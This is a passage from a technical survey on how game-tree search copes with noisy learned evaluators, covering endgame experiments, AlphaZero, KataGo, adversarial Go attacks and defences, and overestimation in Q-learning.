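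The quality of play followed the corrected measure. The experimenters played out 25,233 positions against a perfect defence and counted how many moves White needed beyond the minimum. With noise of a quarter of a move, White played almost perfectly without any search. With more noise, up to about three moves, play improved with search depth up to a plateau that depended on the noise level. With noise above about three moves, White could not deliver mate within the 50 moves allowed.

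These results rule out the simplest version of the opponent argument, in which the opponent's turns cancel the searching player's optimism. Black had half the turns in the tree, and the values were still optimistic. White played better anyway because the bias left the order of the moves mostly unchanged. The results are compatible with a weaker version, in which the opponent keeps the optimism from growing very large, but they don't show that the opponent was why play improved. A bias common to all the moves is harmless with or without an opponent, and Luštrek's account of how minimax reduces noise doesn't depend on having an opponent either.

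Jones pointed out in a forum post, *Minimax, noisy evaluations, PUCT*, that the bias is also harmless only if the search follows every line to the same depth. With two moves per position, the bias of $0.30\sigma$ favours whoever chooses last before the leaves, so the scores of two equally good moves can differ by $0.6\sigma$ if the search below one ends with our choice and the search below the other ends with the opponent's. Jones wondered whether this partly explained why DeepMind found averaging better than taking the maximum in its tree searches, which follow some lines much further than others. Sadikov and colleagues had listed mixed depths as something to test next.

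*Minimax Pathology and Real Number Minimax Model* remarked that nobody knew how general the king-and-rook result was. That experiment used a real game but added artificial noise to each position independently, so the positions had no shared errors.

### A trained network on solved endgames

*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, 2021) studied natural errors by testing Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, against tablebases. Leela's neural network outputs a *policy*, which gives each move a probability that MCTS uses to decide where to search, and a *value*, which is the evaluator and scores the leaves. Haque compared a strong network with an early version that had received only 60 updates since random play. He counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result under perfect play, for example from a win to a draw.

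The table shows the total number of mistakes across six four-piece endgames, which together contain 20.6 million positions where the choice of move affects the result. Each simulation is one round of MCTS. With no simulations, the program plays the move with the highest policy probability.

| Network | No search | 400 simulations | 800 simulations | 1,600 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,061,880 | 171,936 | 115,659 | 79,991 |
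| Strong | 47,581 | 714 | 249 | 89 |

The largest search removed 96% of the weak network's mistakes and 99.8% of the strong network's. We would expect this if search can use a refutation only when the evaluator scores the resulting position as worse, although the strong network also has a better policy to guide the search. More mistakes remained in harder endgames. In a sample of positions with king, queen and rook against king and queen, the strong network's error rate fell from 1.86% without search to 0.028% with 1,600 simulations.

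Much of this improvement probably has nothing to do with the opponent. The program without search doesn't use its evaluator, so just evaluating the position after each move can correct its choice. In one endgame with a queen on each side, the policy gave a slightly higher probability to a move that only draws than to a winning move. But the evaluator gave the drawing move 0.007 and the winning move 0.348, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and search switched to the winning move after a few simulations. Search also solved most positions in which the result was only a few moves away, however poor the policy was there. This fits the explanation that deeper search helps by reaching positions whose result is certain.

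In other positions, the opponent's turns corrected an optimistic error slowly. In one, White has a king and a pawn about to promote, and Black has a king and a rook. The value output gave 0.91 to a king move that only draws and 0.85 to one that wins. After 1,600 simulations the program still chose the drawing move. When Haque extended the search, the simulated opponent brought down the inflated score and the program found the win, but this took about 12,000 simulations, more than seven times the largest budget in the main experiment.

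Excessive pessimism can do just as much harm. In an endgame with one pawn on each side, the winning move scored 0.11 and a drawing move 0.15. In the winning line, both pawns promote, and White then wins Black's queen with a series of checks. The evaluator rated the positions along this line as close to a draw until White's eighth move, when the score jumped to 0.99. The opponent's turns could not have corrected this mistake, because the evaluator was underrating the right move. The search had to get past the misjudged positions, and the program needed about 2,700 simulations to settle on the win.

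Search sometimes replaced a correct choice with a wrong one. Of the 89 mistakes that remained at 1,600 simulations, 19 were in positions where the policy alone chose correctly and search chose wrongly at all three budgets. In a position from the five-piece sample, the program chose a winning move for the first 36 simulations, a drawing move from then until simulation 80,187, and a winning move after that. Haque identified this as a local case of search pathology and concluded that search does harm when the value output is consistently wrong throughout the positions below a move. The models predicted that search would struggle with such shared errors.

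### Training an evaluator on its own lookahead

Errors can also spread during training, when a program uses its evaluator's scores to teach the same evaluator. Boige and colleagues tested a method of this kind called *approximate value iteration*. During training, the program plays against itself, usually choosing the move its network rates highest and sometimes a random one. At every position it looks only one move ahead, takes the negamax value of the resulting positions, and trains the network to predict that value.

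Training did not diverge in any of the 20 runs on Connect Four or the 20 runs on 7×7 Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. In theory it could have diverged, because the method trains a network on targets that come from its own estimates, using data from exploratory play. Researchers call this combination the "deadly triad" because it can make the estimates unstable or even make them grow without limit.

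The simpler method was compared with an AlphaZero program that had the same network body and the same amount of training data. AlphaZero's evaluator learns from the final results of self-play games instead of from one-move lookahead. Measured against true values computed by solvers, the simpler method had a lower average error in both games, even compared with a version of AlphaZero that ran 512 simulations per move.

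In direct matches, where a win counts +1 and a loss −1, the simpler program averaged −0.09 against that version in Connect Four and +0.38 in Hex. It evaluated at most seven positions per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex, compared with AlphaZero's 512. When Boige and colleagues also replaced the evaluator in AlphaZero's deeper search with the simpler program's, AlphaZero made fewer result-changing mistakes against the perfect solver at every search budget they tried.

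Boige and colleagues offered an explanation for the stability, which they describe as a hypothesis. In problems without an opponent, the optimizer's curse tends to make training targets too high, and the excess can build up as training carries it back to earlier positions. In a game, an overestimate for one player becomes an underestimate for the other one ply earlier, so errors may alternate in sign instead of accumulating.

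Suppose Red and Yellow are playing Connect Four, and the network overrates a position for Yellow. One ply earlier, this appears as an underestimate of the same size for Red. The error still favours Yellow, so changing its sign does not reduce it. Under the hypothesis, however, the new errors added by each player's choices can cancel. If taking the maximum adds an average excess $c$ for the player who is choosing, each of Red's turns shifts the value towards Red by $c$, and each of Yellow's shifts it back by $c$. The total added after any number of turns is then either 0 or $c$ in one player's favour. If only Red were choosing, it would grow by $c$ on each of Red's turns.

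Suppose every position offers seven equally good moves and the network's scores, which run from −1 to +1, have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the seven scores is then about 0.07 too high on average. If Red alone were choosing, this excess could add up to 1.4 over Red's 21 turns in a full game of Connect Four, enough to make a certain loss look like an advantage. When the players alternate, the excess would stay at or below 0.07. Real positions rarely offer seven equally good moves, so the actual figures would be smaller.

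Alternating between the two players' moves cannot correct an error that the evaluated positions share. If the network overrates a formation for Red wherever it appears, the error keeps favouring Red until the search reaches a true game result that corrects it.

The experiments don't show whether cancellation of this kind occurred. Boige and colleagues report three measures, none of which shows whether the scores were too high or too low: the average absolute error; *regret*, the average value lost by playing the program's choice instead of the best move; and how often the program did worse against the solver than the starting position allowed. Subtracting the solver's true value from each score, then grouping the differences by whose turn it is and how many moves remain, would show whether the bias alternates. The king-and-rook study measured the direction of bias, but for artificial noise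 rather than a trained network.

The stability may also come from the games being short, since the true results at the end keep correcting the network. Connect Four lasts at most 42 moves and 7×7 Hex at most 49. If the program could store every position's value exactly, the method would reach the true values after no more rounds than the longest game has moves. On artificial games with known values, however, too many updates per batch of new data harmed stability, so Boige and colleagues had to reduce them.

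### When the self-play opponent misses the refutation

AlphaZero's training depends more directly on its opponent. If the program plays on from a lost position against a copy of itself and the copy misses the winning reply, the program wins a game it should have lost. Training then teaches the evaluator to rate the lost position as good.

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, measured how often this happens by training AlphaZero programs on Connect Four and checking 60 of their self-play games with a perfect solver. The player to move was losing in 814 positions but went on to win from 117 of them, or 14%. Several of these positions can come from one game, so the number of separate missed wins is smaller. The games came from fully trained programs, but self-play during training creates the same problem.

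This may partly explain why approximate value iteration learned more accurate values than AlphaZero in Boige and colleagues' experiments. Its training target uses the reply that the evaluator scores as best, whether or not the opponent played it, so a refutation that the opponent overlooks can still lower the target if the evaluator scores it correctly. AlphaZero's game results also contain noise from the exploratory moves it plays in training, and the comparison doesn't separate the two causes.

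Kong and colleagues also tested AlphaZero on Chomp, in which players take turns removing a square from a rectangular grid together with every square below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top left corner loses. On square boards, the first player can win by leaving two arms of equal length and then copying the opponent's moves. AlphaZero found the right move on every winning turn in the square-board games they show. The larger rectangular boards have no such simple strategy, and AlphaZero chose a winning move in only 61% of winning positions on a 9×10 board and 47% on a 10×11 board. It typically became reliable only late in the game, when most of the squares were gone.

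Chomp resembles the artificial games in which a won position has very few winning moves, and it gives the evaluator few visible clues until the end. Both players lack these clues, so playing against a copy does little to expose the evaluator's mistakes. Adding the solver's choices to the training data made a large difference. AlphaZero then played all 60 test games on the 10×11 board without an error, but it was still right on only 83% of positions reached by random moves. Its training had prepared it best for the positions that good play reaches.

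In Connect Four, the same help from the solver raised the share of moves that matched the solver's from 79% to 85%. This measure is strict because a slower win counts as a mismatch. But the help didn't reduce the share of lost positions that the losing side went on to win, which was 17% with it and 14% without. The experiments used three training runs per program and modest training, so a larger program might miss fewer refutations.

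### Testing the opponent's contribution

None of these experiments compares search with an opponent to search without one on the same game, so they can't measure the opponent's contribution. Removing Black's moves from the king-and-rook endgame would change the problem, because White would mate much sooner. In a fairer control, the program would look up a best defence in the tablebase whenever Black has to move in the tree, and follow only that move. Every position would keep its true value, because Black would still defend perfectly, but only White would choose between noisy scores.

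In the simple model with four equally good moves for White, a search covering 16 of White's turns would reach about 4 billion leaves, and the best-looking score would be about $6.3\sigma$ too high. When Black chose between two replies, the score was $1.4\sigma$ too high. The gap would be smaller in the real endgame, where the largest error among 28,056 positions is only about $4\sigma$. It would be more important to measure how well White plays in each version, since the extra optimism might do little harm if the noise were the same everywhere. The experiment would be more informative if some regions of the table were noisier than others, or if neighbouring positions shared their errors.

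Puzzles are a less direct substitute, and their results conflict. *Thinking Too Much* reports that Sadikov and Bratko found pessimistic evaluators prevented search pathology in the eight-puzzle, where a single player slides tiles into order. That would fit the idea that pessimism can partly replace an opponent. But the paper also reports that Luštrek found pathology disappeared in small artificial trees with a class of evaluators that are optimistic because they never overestimate the distance to the goal.

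Search can also easily reach the end of a small game, where no evaluator is needed. Boige and colleagues therefore tested Othello and 9×9 Go as well. Training remained stable, and putting their evaluator into the search of MiniZero, an existing AlphaZero-style program, improved its play. With only one move of lookahead, though, their own program was weaker than MiniZero. Without a solver, these tests measure playing strength against one opponent, not the size or direction of the remaining errors.

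Testing an evaluator against a perfect opponent can miss some of its errors. The defender in the king-and-rook study always chose a reply that delays mate as long as possible against perfect play. A different reply might lose faster against a perfect player but lead to a position that White's evaluator misjudges. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) uses a stricter standard. It proves that a specially constructed network achieves the true value from all 104,399 unfinished positions in a small version of Connect Four, whatever legal moves the opponent makes. This version has four columns and five rows, and three in a row wins. Full-size chess and Go have far too many positions for this kind of check, so the weaknesses of strong programs become known only when an opponent finds them.

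## How strong chess and Go programs behave, and how they are beaten

DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. It used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) instead of strict minimax. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) argues that a neural network can represent far more about a position than a handwritten formula, but may also introduce spurious errors. According to the paper, minimax carries the biggest of these errors to the root of the tree, whereas MCTS averages many scores and lets the errors cancel. This argument counts against the idea that the opponent's turns correct the evaluator.

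AlphaZero's results made this argument persuasive. It played 100 games of chess against Stockfish 8, a champion program with a handwritten evaluator. Stockfish used *alpha-beta search*, which finds the same value as minimax but skips branches that can't affect it. With a minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero also gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did.

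The match can't show how much of this came from averaging, because the two programs had different evaluators and ran on different hardware. Silver and colleagues noted that earlier chess programs with MCTS were much weaker than those with alpha-beta search, so averaging alone did not make a program strong.

The mathematical models support only part of the argument. A minimax value is the score of one leaf, including that leaf's error. If 10,000 leaves have independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, their average is typically off by only $0.01\sigma$. But minimax doesn't usually select the leaf with the biggest error, and in a deep tree with ten moves per position, its value is off by only about $\sigma$. Averaging also doesn't reduce errors that the leaves share, so if half the variance is common to all 10,000 leaves, their average is still typically off by $0.71\sigma$.

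Averaging also has a drawback, since a refutation lowers a move's score only gradually. But AlphaZero still relies on a simulated opponent to find the refutation.

### Minimax with learned evaluators

If minimax badly amplified a neural network's errors, programs that combine minimax with a neural network should play poorly. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2021), in *Minimax Strikes Back*, tested this with *unbounded minimax*, a little-used algorithm from the 1990s that has no fixed search depth. The program repeatedly starts from the current position and follows the best-scoring move for each side until it reaches a position whose moves it hasn't explored. It then scores every position one move further on and uses those scores to update the minimax values of the earlier positions.

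This procedure keeps searching below an overrated move, because it looks best, until its score falls or time runs out. It may never search an underrated move as thoroughly. The version that played best chooses the move it followed most often during the search, which may not be the one with the highest value at the end.

In the first comparison, unbounded minimax and MCTS each played Hex on an 11×11 board against MoHex 2.0, a former computer champion. With the same value network and the same amount of network time per move, unbounded minimax won 79% of its games and MCTS won at most 54%. A second comparison used networks from Polygames, an AlphaZero-style system whose networks for 10×10 Othello and Breakthrough (a race to get a piece across the board) had won a 2020 tournament. The table shows how often unbounded minimax, with its own networks, beat Polygames. Each entry covers 600 games.

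| Time per move | Breakthrough | Othello 8×8 | Othello 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 66% | 97% | 98% |
| 5 seconds | 46% | 94% | 79% |
| 15 seconds | 35% | 71% | 71% |

Polygames averaged 3.25 seconds per move in the fastest games, so a lack of time did not cause its losses there. MCTS with the same networks as unbounded minimax won at most 33%, 75% and 37% of the fastest games, so much of the advantage came from the search. But the lead shrank with longer thinking times and disappeared in Breakthrough, which is consistent with AlphaZero using extra time better than Stockfish did.

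*Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (Cohen-Solal, 2025) extended the comparison to 22 games, including chess and 9×9 Go, with about 2,700 matches per game for each algorithm. Every algorithm played against a faster implementation of unbounded minimax, so negative scores were expected. With ten seconds per move, unbounded minimax averaged −23%, where −100% means losing every match. Alpha-beta search averaged −54%, and MCTS with the same learned evaluators averaged −77%. Unbounded minimax's score fell to −34% when it played the move with the highest final value instead of the move it had followed most often during the search. The most-followed rule draws on the whole search, so one inflated score near the end has little effect. Some protection against isolated errors therefore seems useful even when a program backs up values by minimax.

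These comparisons favour minimax because MCTS ran without the kind of policy network that AlphaZero's version depends on, and because the evaluators came from Descent, a training method based on minimax. However, Cohen-Solal and Cazenave found that greater exploration weakened MCTS in Hex even with Polygames networks, which had learned from MCTS. With 1,600 simulations per move and no policy guidance, a version that always followed the move with the highest average value beat a more exploratory one in 65% of games. Both results suggest that concentrating on the strongest replies matters more than averaging over many.

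Chess programs now succeed with both minimax and MCTS. Stockfish added a neural evaluator in 2020 while keeping alpha-beta search, a form of minimax, and has remained among the strongest programs. Leela Chess Zero uses MCTS, and *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) mentions that a version of it won a Top Chess Engine Championship cup. Stockfish's success shows that minimax doesn't have to make a network's errors unmanageable. It doesn't prove that the opponent's turns correct the evaluator, since both methods simulate an opponent.

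### Refutations beyond the horizon

The simulated opponent can choose the right reply every time and still fail to expose a bad move. This happens when the program can delay the damage beyond the depth it searches, which chess programmers call the *horizon effect*.

Suppose our bishop is trapped and the opponent can capture it next move. We can delay this by pushing a pawn to attack the opponent's queen, and the opponent's best answer is to capture the pawn. The evaluator counts pieces, with a pawn worth 1, a bishop 3 and a queen 9. The program searches three plies: our move, the reply and our next move.

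If the program makes a quiet move, the opponent takes the bishop and the score is −3. If the program pushes the pawn, the opponent could still take the bishop, but the program would then take the queen and reach +6. The opponent does better by taking the pawn, and that line ends at −1 with the bishop still on the board. The program therefore pushes the pawn, because −1 is better than −3. On the next turn the bishop is still trapped, and if another pawn can attack the queen, the program gives up that pawn too. When it has no more pawns to offer, the opponent takes the bishop, and the program has lost 5 instead of 3.

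The simulated opponent chose the best reply each time by taking the pawn, but the bishop's capture came too late for a three-ply search to count it. If the program had only one pawn to offer, a five-ply search would count the full loss of 4, and the program would accept −3 immediately. With two pawns, the same search would still count only −2 and the program would delay, so it would need seven plies. Each available delay adds two plies to the depth required.

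Programmers have partial remedies. Silver and colleagues describe how Stockfish kept searching at the leaves until it had resolved captures and other immediate tactics, and searched further after checks and other forcing moves. In the example, this would reveal the capture of the bishop just after the third ply. It would not help if the opponent's king first needed a quiet move to reach the bishop, because the search would stop before any capture was available. MCTS and unbounded minimax have no fixed depth, but a delay still lengthens the line, so they also need more search to reach the damage.

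### Fortresses

A *fortress* in chess is a position in which the weaker side can hold a draw despite having far less material. For example, a king, a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board can't beat a lone king in the corner where the pawn would promote, if the bishop can't attack that corner. The defender moves the king back and forth, and the attacker can't force it out because taking away its remaining moves gives stalemate.

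An evaluator that counts pieces gives the attacker about +4 after every sensible move by either side. The search assumes the opponent will choose the reply with the lowest score, but since they all score about the same, no reply exposes the error. A chess player may claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so a search would have to look 100 plies ahead to find the true result. Until it reaches that depth, searching deeper leaves the score almost unchanged, whereas in a position that is really winning, it often finds progress.

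The error can affect play long before the fortress appears. Suppose an attacking program can either trade pieces into this drawn ending, which it scores at +4, or keep a more complicated position, which it scores at +2 but which is actually winning. It will trade, and searching deeper won't change that choice unless the search reaches the draw.

If the defender still has a choice, the simulated opponent may not even enter the fortress. Suppose the defender can give up a last pawn to reach the corner, or keep the pawn and lose slowly. The evaluator scores the fortress −4 from the defender's side and the losing line −3, so the simulated defender keeps the pawn, and the program misses the draw that a real opponent could reach. This is the kind of shared error that prevents the opponent's turns from correcting the evaluator in the mathematical models. Tablebases remove the problem for endings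 with few pieces, but they don't cover fortresses in positions with more pieces.

### Two meaningless stones

Researchers have also deliberately looked for weaknesses, which is a harder test than ordinary play against strong programs. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues took positions from recorded Go games and added one or two stones, which had to leave the best move and the chances of winning nearly unchanged, as judged by a strong program searching 800 simulations. The researchers also gave this program the best move from the original position as a hint, in case the extra stones misled it too.

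The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against neural networks playing without search. Against KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, it succeeded on 58% of a set of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games when KataGo used 50 MCTS simulations per move. An attack counted as successful if it found at least one suitable position in the game. In one example, KataGo no longer found the capture of a large group of white stones and moved to save four of its own instead. Amateur players agreed that the target's move was obviously inferior in 90% of the examples they checked.

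Lan and colleagues explain the failure of search through the policy network. AlphaZero-style programs repeatedly try the move with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average score of move $a$ so far, $P(a)$ is its prior probability from the policy network, $N$ is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and $n(a)$ is the number that tried $a$. The constant $c$ controls exploration. If the network gives the right move too low a probability, the second term is tiny and the program may not try the move.

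Suppose $c$ is 1, the right move has a prior of 0.001, and the program initially scores it 0.1 below the current favourite. After 50 simulations, the move's exploration bonus is only 0.007. The program won't try it until about 12,000 simulations have passed through the position.

The same formula selects the simulated opponent's replies. If the policy network assigns a refutation a very low probability, the program may not examine it for thousands of simulations, even if the evaluator would immediately score the resulting position as bad for the program. The simulated opponent can therefore miss a refutation either because the evaluator misjudges it or because the policy network gives it too little probability for the search to try it.

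The attack is limited evidence about real play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) points out that the added stones give KataGo a move history unlike any in its training, in which it has just chosen a poor move. An attacker who could place the opponent's stones would also have easier ways to win. And 50 simulations is fewer than the 128 at which Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman.

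### An adversary that plays by the rules

Wang and colleagues avoided these objections by training a program, which they call an *adversary*, to beat KataGo in ordinary games. The adversary learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. When its search reached KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's network to predict the move. It therefore searched for moves that would beat KataGo in particular, whereas a program in normal self-play searches for moves that would beat a copy of itself.

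Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind on points. When both players pass, the game ends and the rules decide the winner. This adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but could no longer exploit it once KataGo searched 32 or more positions per move (Go programmers call these *visits*). The opponent's turns in the search are supposed to help in cases like this, because the adversary can refute KataGo's pass with a single reply, its own pass, and the rules then give the true result without an evaluator.

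A second adversary found a weakness that search didn't fix so easily. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones, so KataGo's stones form a ring. It then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. Beginners can see the danger, and the adversary loses to human amateurs. Yet it won every game when KataGo played without search and 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move.

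Searching much more helped KataGo, but it still lost most games. The adversary won 82% of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits and 72% of 50 games with ten million, which would take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. With only 50 games, the true win rate at ten million visits could plausibly be from 58% to 84%. The adversary used 600 visits, and giving it more didn't help. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer to beat KataGo running at 100,000 visits.

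KataGo simulated an opponent's reply at every other level of its search tree, but it used its own two networks to choose those replies. The value network wrongly rated ring-shaped groups as safe, so the search undervalued the opponent's moves to finish surrounding them. The policy network had learned mainly from self-play, where such groups are rare, so little in its training would have led it to suggest those moves. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often did not predict a loss until one move before the capture.

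Wang and colleagues examined ten games that KataGo had lost using 1,600 visits. In each, an expert found the last position from which KataGo could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of these positions. The evaluator still misjudged the ring, but the larger search could look far enough ahead to reach the capture.

The adversary adapted to larger searches. In a sample of 25 games against KataGo with 1,600 visits, the capture came on average 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. In 25 games by a further-trained adversary against KataGo with ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. The longer delay exploits the horizon effect by hiding the capture from a larger search. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and gave it a billion visits, but it still chose a losing move in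 all five.

The fall in the adversary's win rate may exaggerate how much search improves KataGo's judgement. The adversary usually predicts KataGo's moves as if KataGo did not search, and these predictions become less accurate as KataGo searches more. In an earlier test, an adversary that also simulated KataGo's search won all its games against opponents that sometimes beat the simpler version. With more search, KataGo may also form fewer rings without judging them any better.

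### Defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. The original adversary then won none of its 50 games against a later network that used only 32 visits. But after more training against the updated networks, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own method, after its developer had added more attack positions. The second was a nine-round arms race, in which each round trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then the adversary against the improved KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table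 shows how often ring attacks beat each program after the adversary had trained against it.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Go program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

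The defences made attacks harder. In the arms race, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the previous adversary in over 95% of games at 256 visits. Yet a separate adversary beat the final KataGo in 81% of games at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the computing power spent on that KataGo. More search helped against this adversary, which won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. The final adversary from the arms race took more computing power to train but remained dangerous at much higher visit counts.

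Training on attack positions also didn't protect KataGo from a completely different attack. A new adversary induced KataGo to give away two stones when the rule against repeating an earlier board position prevented it from capturing one back. This brought one of the adversary's dead groups back to life, and the adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits. KataGo's network received the moves forbidden by the repetition rule as input, so missing information didn't cause the failure. This attack also became less effective when KataGo searched more.

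The transformer result makes the convolutional network an unlikely cause of the problem. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that trains against an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may never explore the positions that both misjudge. This would also explain why the simulated opponent fails during search, since its policy and value networks learned from games in which nobody exploited the ring. Training against an outside adversary adds such games, but KataGo seems to learn defences against particular shapes without learning the general rule that human players apply easily.

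Defending against a known attack takes much less computing power than finding a new one. In the arms race, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure, particularly if researchers find faster ways to generate varied attacks.

### What unlimited search would achieve

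A program with unlimited time would avoid all these failures. Chess and Go are finite games, so it could follow every line to its end and play perfectly, however bad its evaluator. Wang and colleagues accept this, and in their experiments KataGo corrected some of its mistakes when given larger search budgets, still far short of that limit.

Even in theory, a search reaches this limit only if it eventually examines the lines that matter. *Completeness of Unbounded Best-First Minimax and Descent Minimax* (Cohen-Solal, 2026) explains how basic unbounded minimax can miss a winning strategy forever. Suppose the program has established that one move leads to a draw, worth 0, while the evaluator is too pessimistic about a winning move and gives it −0.2. The drawing move has the higher value, so the program returns to it in every round, learns nothing new, and never examines the positions that follow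 the winning move.

The remedy, known as *completion*, is to mark positions whose true value the search has established and use further rounds to search the others. Cohen-Solal proved that, with completion, unbounded minimax finds a best strategy in finite time in any finite two-player game without chance or hidden information. With ten seconds per move, the version with completion scored an average of 6.3% across 22 games, compared with −6.3% for the version without it. Most of the benefit came from a few games, such as Ataxx and Othello, and there was no clear difference in about half the games.

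True results matter at ordinary budgets too. *On some improvements to Unbounded Minimax* (Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2025) measured how much worse a program scores without them. Removing completion lowered the average score against a standard version by about 5 percentage points. Also replacing the actual results of finished games with the evaluator's estimates brought the total loss to about 13 points on average. The loss was 37 points in 9×9 Go and about 90 in Xiangqi (Chinese chess), but close to zero in Hex. All the versions had an opponent in the tree, so the difference must come from information about true results.

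Once a search has established the true result, the evaluator no longer affects the answer, so the convergence guarantee holds equally for an excellent evaluator and a useless one. Convergence therefore supports the explanation that search works by reaching results that are certain, which does not require an opponent. It does not show whether the opponent's turns correct the evaluator before the search gets that far.

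Exhaustive search is also unlikely to help much at a realistic budget. A Go position has around 250 legal moves, so examining every line eight plies deep would require about $1.5 \times 10^{19}$ positions. Alpha-beta search with perfect move ordering would still need nearly 8 billion, more than the billion visits that failed to rescue KataGo. KataGo can look much further than eight plies along lines its networks select, but the ring attack works because they select badly. A larger budget rescues some positions, but an adversary trained against it can learn to set longer traps.

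## Planning without an opponent when results can be checked

Puzzles, path-finding and video games are good tests of whether search needs an opponent to correct an imperfect evaluator, because results can be checked exactly. If search does need one, a program searching alone should play badly, and more search should make it play worse. Single-agent programs do overestimate more as they learn, but several search very successfully with learned evaluators, so something other than an opponent must be correcting the errors.

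### Overestimation in Q-learning

*Q-learning* is a standard method for learning from rewards by trial and error. The program keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. When the action brings a reward $r$ and leads to a new state $s'$, the program updates its estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The rule looks like negamax with the same discount $\gamma$ on later rewards but no minus sign, so every turn belongs to a maximizing player. Many versions move the estimate only part of the way to the new value.

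Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, showed how the maximum turns unbiased noise into optimism. If $n$ actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent error spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$, the updated value is too high on average by

$$\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

This is the optimizer's curse, but here the upward error feeds back into learning. It becomes part of the estimate, and the update for the previous step takes a maximum over estimates that already include it.

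Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and has five equally good actions at every step, with $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Each maximum is about 0.067 too high on average. The move that reaches the goal is worth 1. The move before it should be worth 0.95, but the program learns $0.95 \times 1.067 = 1.013$, which is higher than the value of the final move. Twenty moves before the final one, the true value is 0.36 and the learned value is about 1.17. Because the learned values rise with distance from the goal, a robot that follows them moves away from the goal.

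This is a worst case, because actions are rarely equally good at every step. Thrun and Schwartz also calculated how accurate the estimates must be in a milder case, where only one update is too high. To learn a 60-step path with five actions, the errors must stay below about 0.0094, which is less than 1% of the final reward. In their experiments with a simulated robot, learning failed completely at a discount of 0.98. With one type of network, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no true value could be above 1.

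Thrun and Schwartz expected games to suffer less from this problem because usually only a few moves in a game are good, not because there is an opponent. If the best move is worth 0.3 more than the next one and no error exceeds 0.1, taking the maximum always selects the best move and adds no bias. In navigation, many moves are about equally good, so more errors can affect the maximum. Some of the difference between games and single-agent tasks may therefore come from how close the options are in value.

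Noise in the rewards can have the same effect as noise in the evaluator. In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt gave a Q-learning program 170 ways to bet a dollar on roulette and the option to stop playing. Nearly every bet loses about 5 cents on average, so stopping is best. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, the program valued each bet at more than $22. A better learning-rate schedule reduced this only to under $10. Under standard conditions, Q-learning would eventually reach the correct values, but it would need far more than 100,000 rounds.

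Van Hasselt's remedy was to learn two sets of estimates from separate experience. One set picks the action and the other supplies its value:

$$Q_A(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q_B\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_A(s',a')\big)$$

If an action looks best in the first set because of a lucky error, the second set is unlikely to contain the same error. The method sometimes underestimates values, but on roulette it approached the correct values much faster than Q-learning did. In a small grid world its values were about as inaccurate as Q-learning's, yet it earned much higher rewards. As in the king-and-rook endgame, the quality of the choices did not depend only on the accuracy of the values.

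Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, tested whether DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning that had reached human-level scores on many Atari video games, overestimates rewards. They compared its estimates with the rewards its best learned play actually earned, and found overestimation in all 49 games they tested. In two games, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the scores dropped just as the estimates began to rise sharply. These games are deterministic, so random rewards did not cause the overestimation.

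Changing only DQN's learning target, as in Double Q-learning, raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7% of a human tester's, but the score in Centipede fell from 63% to 21%. DQN had already played Pong perfectly despite slight overestimation. The second set of estimates came from an older copy of the same network, so both sets could still contain the same errors. When van Hasselt and colleagues copied the network a third as often and adjusted exploration and the network's last layer, scores improved further in a test that began from positions reached by a human expert.

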